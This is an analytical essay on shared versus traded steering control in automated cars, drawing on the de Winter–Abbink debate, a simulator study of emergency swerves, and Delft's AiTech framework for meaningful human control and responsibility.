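De Winter's most striking numbers come from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), in which 48 people drove a simulated car at 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle entered the lane about one second ahead, and the automation swerved left to avoid it.

For a third of the drivers, the car ignored the steering wheel during the swerve, so the automation steered alone. The others shared control with either strong guidance or guidance about a third as stiff. All the drivers had been told that the automation would always help. It helped with eight obstacles, then failed on the last drive. For half of each group it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle. The table gives the number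 of collisions.

| What the automation did | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered around the obstacle | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Swerved into traffic for no reason | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Ignored an obstacle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

When the automation worked, drivers interfered with it, probably because they were startled and resisted the wheel. When it swerved for no reason, drivers with strong guidance said they recognized the mistake but could not override it in time. Abbink's rule that a human must be able to overpower the guidance is therefore not enough in an emergency, where the human also needs time to do so. The differences in the last row could be due to chance.

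De Winter uses these rates to estimate collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation acts correctly in 99% of them and swerves into traffic in the other 1%. For strong guidance the sum is

990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 55

The same calculation gives 10 collisions for automation alone and 228 for weak guidance. He adds that automation alone would cause fewer crashes even if it were only 75% reliable. That claim depends on the type of failure, as recomputing the estimate from the study's rates shows.

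| Reliability and type of failure | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, otherwise swerves into traffic | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 75%, otherwise swerves into traffic | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 75%, otherwise ignores the obstacle | 188 | 160 | 232 |

His claim about 75% holds narrowly when the automation fails by swerving wrongly. Each failure rate comes from eight drivers, and if one more driver with strong guidance had avoided the crash, the 254 would have dropped to 223. If the automation instead fails by doing nothing, strong guidance performs better. At 99% reliability, automation alone performs much better whichever way it fails.

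The way the estimate combines the rates is also a problem. The wrong swerves happened on a clear road, so they are false alarms rather than a share of emergencies, and their number depends on how far people drive. At the study's rates, automation alone has the fewest collisions as long as it makes fewer than about 360 wrong swerves for every 1,000 real emergencies. A decent system should stay below that, so de Winter's conclusion probably holds for emergencies of this kind.

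### Whether emergency systems count

Abbink's exception for emergency braking also covers emergency steering. He puts both in a separate category, "envelope protection", because they act only in specific cases beyond human control and are no use for ordinary driving.

De Winter calls this a "No true Scotsman" argument, in which someone protects a general claim by ruling out the counterexamples. He compares it to critics' decision that chess did not require real intelligence after a computer beat the world champion.

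The accusation is a little unfair. In 2018, four years before the debate, Abbink and his co-authors had already limited shared control to tasks that either party could do alone. But it isn't clear that emergency steering falls outside that limit. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, six of the eight drivers in the weak-guidance group steered around the obstacle when the automation did nothing. They may have been unusually ready for it, having met obstacles throughout the session, but they could evidently do the task alone.

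The experiment provides little evidence about Abbink's main target, though, which is the loss of attention during long stretches of automated driving. Its participants steered by hand until the obstacle appeared. A car could also combine lane-keeping guidance with automatic emergency steering, as de Winter and colleagues suggest, although engineers would still have to decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

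### Petermeijer's answer

Bastiaan Petermeijer, who wrote the debate paper with them, thinks both men picked convenient evidence. He points out that Abbink overlooks how imperfect automation is also annoying under shared control. He also rejects de Winter's use of the statistic that human error causes nearly all accidents. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so if the car works as designed, only the driver can be blamed for an accident.

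Petermeijer's own hypothesis is that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are. In a simple environment, automation can detect its limits early enough to give the driver plenty of time to take over, so trading works well. Mercedes-Benz's system, for example, lets drivers turn to other activities on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and gives them ten seconds' warning. In moderately complex traffic, failures come with little warning, so shared control works better because the driver is already steering and can correct them. In a crowded city centre, he expects even shared control to need switching off. He expects traded control to suit more situations as the technology improves.

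Two studies compare traded and shared control directly. In one, a 2022 test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues, the same automation guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one in both modes. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they corrected the path while the guidance stayed on, but they felt it pushing back. They preferred shared control, at least in that situation.

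The other comparison used shared control to ease the handover from car to driver. In *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis that Abbink and Petermeijer supervised, van Dintel (2019) had 30 people do something else while a simulated car drove itself, then gave them five or seven seconds to take over. In one condition they got full control back at once, and in the other the guidance stayed on after they took the wheel. With guidance they held a steadier course but passed closer to obstacles. The guidance was set to make every lane change last four seconds, however urgent it was, which may have kept drivers from swerving sharply. The publisher's summary of the later article, *SAE Level-3 Automation* (van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021), reports that sharing control improved safety, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller clearance.

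### How reliable the automation is

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly automation will improve. De Winter expects it to handle more and more roads, while Abbink expected slow progress and thought cars would need human correction for the foreseeable future.

Waymo's record since then supports de Winter's view. In 2026, Fortune reported the company's claim that its driverless cars crash far less than human drivers.

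That record shows how reliable one company's automation is without a driver. It doesn't show whether sharing or trading control is safer in a car that needs one, because the safety of a supervised car also depends on how many failures the driver catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's automation fails once every 1,000 km and the driver misses 1% of the failures, so the car crashes once every 100,000 km. If engineers make the automation ten times as reliable, but the driver grows complacent and misses 10%, the crash rate stays the same. Petermeijer cites a similar idea, the "lumberjack hypothesis" that the better automation performs routinely, the worse the consequences when it fails.

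### Responsibility and attention

Abbink and De Winter also disagree about what follows from holding the driver responsible. For Abbink, the driver's responsibility determines whether control should be shared or traded. De Winter compares how many lives each approach would save, regardless of who is to blame for the remaining crashes. They could therefore agree on every crash statistic and still recommend different designs.

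Abbink's position also assumes that drivers who keep steering keep paying attention. Petermeijer finds this plausible but sees little evidence for it. He warns that after long use a driver might be "physically engaged (hands-on) but mentally distracted (mind-off)". Such a driver would be holding the wheel when the automation failed but might not notice a hazard in time. Petermeijer wants researchers to compare shared and traded control using identical automation, in both simple and complex traffic, and to collect data from real driving.

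## What AiTech's account of meaningful human control took from shared control

The clearest idea AiTech took from research on shared control is a fairness rule that nobody should have more responsibility for a machine than their authority and ability to control it allow. Abbink's work provided one way to meet that rule. Most of the rest of AiTech's account comes from moral philosophy and computer science.

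### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and no person can properly be held responsible. Autonomous weapons made this problem pressing. If such a weapon kills civilians by mistake, the commander may not have foreseen what it would do, and the programmers did not choose the target. From 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, as Abbink and colleagues recount in their handbook chapter. Many states liked the phrase, partly because it let them avoid defining "autonomy", but nobody had worked out what meaningful human control required.

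Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) begin their theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* with cases that fall short of control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls little that matters morally. Even a person with real influence over the outcome lacks meaningful control if they can't respond properly in the circumstances or don't know what the machine can do.

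Their theory has two conditions, both adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 work on free will. The tracking condition says that a system, including the people as well as the machine, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in the wolf photographs. Even when its answers were right, it was tracking the wrong thing, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

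The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. A responsibility gap can arise when one person understands the system's abilities and another accepts responsibility for its effects. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

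A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore to blame.

### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing give an engineer little guidance on what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which AiTech announced in July 2022, turns them into four properties of a human-AI system. Such a system consists of the people and AI components that interact during operation. The paper's 13 authors, who include Abbink and van den Hoven, come from fields ranging from engineering to philosophy and ethnography.

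The group used a design method called abductive thinking, in which designers start with a goal (here, meaningful human control) and a principle that should achieve it (tracking and tracing), then look for solutions that fit. The group brainstormed solutions, sorted them into themes and condensed the themes into properties. These properties are a reasoned proposal, which the paper illustrates with an automated car and with software that scores job interviews, but does not test.

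Car makers already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the automation should work, such as certain roads and weather. AiTech adds a **moral operational design domain**, which covers what the system *ought* to do. A hammer can injure people, for example, but it ought to be used for driving nails. For a car, the relevant reasons might include preventing accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence, and these can conflict. Engineers can enforce some boundaries, for instance with geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area. The moral boundaries will stay blurred, so people must judge when the system should depart from them.

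The humans and the AI need compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits. If the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software has assigned steering to the driver, nobody is steering. Designers also have to decide how detailed these representations should be. For example, a car may need to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also their age and intentions.

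People who are responsible for a system must have matching ability and authority to control it, or their only role is to take the blame. They must be able to influence the system throughout its operation and bring it back if it leaves its moral domain.

**An AI system's actions should be explicitly linked to responsible humans.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Investigators should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it, which requires logging choices about design, use and policy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

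They call the four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system that completely lacks one is not under such control, but each property comes in degrees, and the paper sets no threshold for how much is enough.

### What the paper borrowed

The debt to shared control is explicit in the property about ability and authority. It adopts a rule from a 2012 article by Frank Flemisch and others:

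responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The AiTech paper borrows its rule about responsibility from an article by Flemisch. Under this rule, people should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. (A later sentence in the paper reverses authority and ability, apparently by mistake.) Flemisch is a colleague of Abbink, who likes to use his horse-and-rider metaphor, and the article appeared in the same journal issue as Abbink, Mulder and Boer's *Haptic shared control*. The rule therefore comes from Abbink's research community, though not from Abbink himself.

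Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then call shared control "a promising approach to keep a balance between control ability and authority". They cite Abbink's papers from 2012 and 2018 and repeat the definition in which human and machine act together in one perception-action cycle. They expect shared control to be most useful when a situation changes quickly in ways the designers did not foresee and a human must adapt, but they offer no new evidence for this. They also warn that assistance can reduce a driver's ability to keep the system within its moral domain, citing an experiment in which Melman, de Winter and Abbink found that steering guidance led people to drive faster.

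The AiTech paper credits the property about compatible representations mainly to research on co-active design and shared mental models, which deals with teamwork between people and software agents. Catholijn Jonker, who co-wrote the AiTech paper, also co-wrote both of the works it cites for this. The only work by Abbink that it cites under this property is about testing models of human drivers. Abbink and his co-authors had already called for continuous feedback about what the automation is doing, which is a similar idea. He may well have argued for the property in the group's discussions, but the similarity doesn't show that he did.

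The other two properties do not clearly come from shared control. The paper suggests envelope protection as a way to keep a system inside its moral domain, but in his debate with de Winter, Abbink put envelope protection in a separate category from shared control.

### Two cars

The example car in the AiTech paper can complete whole trips by itself. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must stay alert, though the car does not check their alertness. When the car needs help, it shows a message and sounds an alarm. If the alarm comes at the last second, the situation can be compared with driving a car that has haptic steering guidance.

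| Property | Hands-off car that warns late | Car with haptic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Moral domain | Someone must decide where the car may drive and whose interests count | Someone must make the same decisions, including how much room the guided path leaves for cyclists |
| Compatible representations | The driver may not know that the automation is near its limits | The driver feels where the automation is steering, but not why |
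| Ability and authority | The driver may take over at any time, but has almost no time to do it | The driver is already steering and can overpower the guidance, given enough time |
| Links to humans | A log can show who was steering | The wheel's position does not show what each side contributed |

The hands-off car breaks the rule about ability because its driver has full authority and, under typical terms of use, full responsibility, but only a second to act. Haptic guidance follows the rule better because the driver never stops steering. But limiting the guidance forces protects the driver's authority more reliably than their ability, as the wrong swerves in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment showed.

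Sharing control also makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. In the model of two springs on one wheel, suppose a log shows the wheel at rest at 7°, with the motor and the driver pulling against each other at 2.4 Nm. The driver's pull is

Kh · (xdes − 7°) = 2.4 Nm

where Kh is the stiffness of the driver's arms and xdes the angle the driver wants. If the arms were tense (0.8 Nm per degree), the driver was aiming for 10°. If they were relaxed (0.2 Nm per degree), the driver was aiming for 19°. The same record fits a driver making room for a van and a driver making a much sharper turn. Grip or muscle sensors might settle the question. Traded control leaves a simpler record of who was steering, though not of whether that person had a fair chance to steer well.

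The forces on the wheel also don't determine who is accountable for the design. Engineers choose how stiff the guidance is and whether its path cuts curves. A driver can feel the result but can't tell from it who made those choices or why.

### Whom people blame

Researchers at AiTech tested whether the public applies anything like the rule about ability. For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), which Abbink co-wrote and cited in the debate, they recruited 250 people with driving licences online. The participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then encountered an unknown situation and signalled its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so and the car crashed.

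Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Fifty people were assigned to each version. Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control on 100-point scales, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were. The researchers excluded 12 people who failed attention checks.

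Participants recognised that distraction reduces a driver's awareness and ability. The study's regression implies average awareness ratings of about 81 for the attentive driver and 34 for the distracted ones, and average ability ratings of about 75 and 41. But participants still held Robyn mainly responsible. In the regression, responsibility ratings were about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for Robyn, and about 65 points lower for the car. Lower ability ratings had no detectable effect on responsibility ratings. For a driver rated 50 points less able, the estimate is 3.5 points less responsibility, with a 99% interval from 11.5 points less to 3.5 points more. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or had simply drifted off also made no detectable difference.

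Beckers and colleagues conclude that people blame drivers more than is reasonable. Many participants defended their blame by writing that the driver had chosen to use the car and knew about the duty to supervise it. The same reasoning traces a drunk driver's responsibility back to the first drink. The researchers answer that drivers often don't realize how supervising a machine wears down their attention. If so, they lack the understanding that tracing responsibility this way requires. This answer is more persuasive for a driver whose mind wanders than for one who decides to read the news.

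The scenarios were hypothetical, and 201 of the 250 participants never or rarely drove with partial automation. In the printed text, the long daydream also lasts "a few seconds", which blurs the comparison between short and long distraction. The more important limit for Abbink's case is that none of the scenarios involved shared control. Beckers and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy, but people might blame a driver who had both hands on the wheel just as much, or more.

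### Control without a hand on the wheel

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that can drive themselves part of the time, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot. They start from the psychologist John Michon's division of driving into planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the car. They think a person does not necessarily control a car just because it responds to them at one of these levels. An engineer might accept that standard, but they object that it could count people as in control "even when they are holding very loose reins".

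On their reason-responsive view, a car should respond to the driver's plans, but also to its designers' plans, traffic law and society's norms. Human control can therefore increase while people do less of the driving. In an earlier example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a car that can't safely deal with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if the road authority gives it a separate lane.

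A driver can have a hand on the wheel without having this kind of control. Obstacles are an obvious reason to steer elsewhere, but in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, driver and guidance together responded to them less well than drivers did alone.

Most of this supplements Abbink's position. The reason-responsive view allows for cars that need no hand on the wheel, and Abbink accepts them too once manufacturers can take responsibility. The view also requires the people in the system to have the skills for their part. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe manufacturers who know the limits of their cars and drivers but use terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to the driver, which is close to what Abbink calls moral scapegoating. Shared control can help keep a driver able to act, and tracking adds the condition that the car respond to the right reasons.

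The two views conflict over who should prevail when the driver and the system disagree. Abbink's 2012 guidelines say that the human operator should always remain in control. The tracking condition gives the driver no such priority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules, but possibly not a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. If a driver wants to do 130 km/h where the limit is 80, a gas pedal that pushes back but can be overpowered still allows it. A speed limiter that nobody in the car can override would prevent it, and so could increase meaningful human control while reducing the driver's own control. Abbink himself departs from the guideline by accepting automatic emergency braking.

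### Shared control in the handbook

Abbink is one of six editors of the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Mecacci, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024). None of its 16 chapters appears to be mainly about shared control, judging by the overview in Abbink and colleagues' introduction. They cite his 2018 paper once, as an example of research on keeping humans involved "when and how it matters". They also take a position close to de Winter's, writing that human control "should not be overrated" because more independent machines can be safer and relaxing control need not create a responsibility gap. Their example is drunk driving, which is no problem for a self-driving car.

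The handbook chapter closest to shared control is *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), with Abbink as third author. It returns to the horse and rider, and concludes that people can either share control or trade it, at different levels. When rider and horse, or driver and car, adapt to each other, the chapter calls the result "symbiotic", a term from Abbink's work. His research entered the handbook most directly through this chapter, but there it is part of a much larger model that extends to organizations and whole societies.

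### Is the concept too vague?

The engineer Mary Cummings criticized meaningful human control in a 2019 article on autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite her for the claim that the concept is ill-defined. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. According to Calvert's summary in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), she argues that people make mistakes when they work with automation and that machines already outperform them at some tasks, so authorities should certify the machines for those tasks.

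AiTech's four properties only partly answer the charge of vagueness. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, and that engineers will need different measures and methods for each system. For example, an engineer could not use the properties alone to determine whether a certain steering stiffness gives the driver enough control.

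Calvert, who also works at Delft, replies that certification already belongs to meaningful human control, because whoever certifies a machine is one of the humans to whom its behaviour can be traced. That removes the rivalry between the two ideas, but it makes the concept even broader and hardly more precise. His framework is more concrete. He puts the user and the machine at the centre as a "system of joint human-machine control", which may be shared or traded, and cites Abbink's 2018 paper for that distinction. Designers, trainers and the immediate environment surround them, with regulators and society further out. These outer groups can change the system through software updates, training or law, while the user and the machine can also learn from experience.

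Calvert, however, leaves the form of joint control to each application and finds tracking hard to capture in the framework. He also uses "shared control" more broadly than Abbink does, for the lower levels of driving automation in general. These levels include cars that steer themselves while the driver only watches, an arrangement Abbink would call traded control.

Another difficulty comes from within AiTech. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp, a co-author of the four-properties paper, argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action. He argues that an engineering version of meaningful human control is morally problematic if it tracks the wrong kind of reasons. On this argument, a car that carries out its driver's intentions could still fail the tracking condition, and better sensors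 or a better-tuned steering wheel would not fix that.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and describe the concept as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. Researchers at Delft are still trying to make it usable, for instance in a doctoral thesis on automated vehicles by Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.
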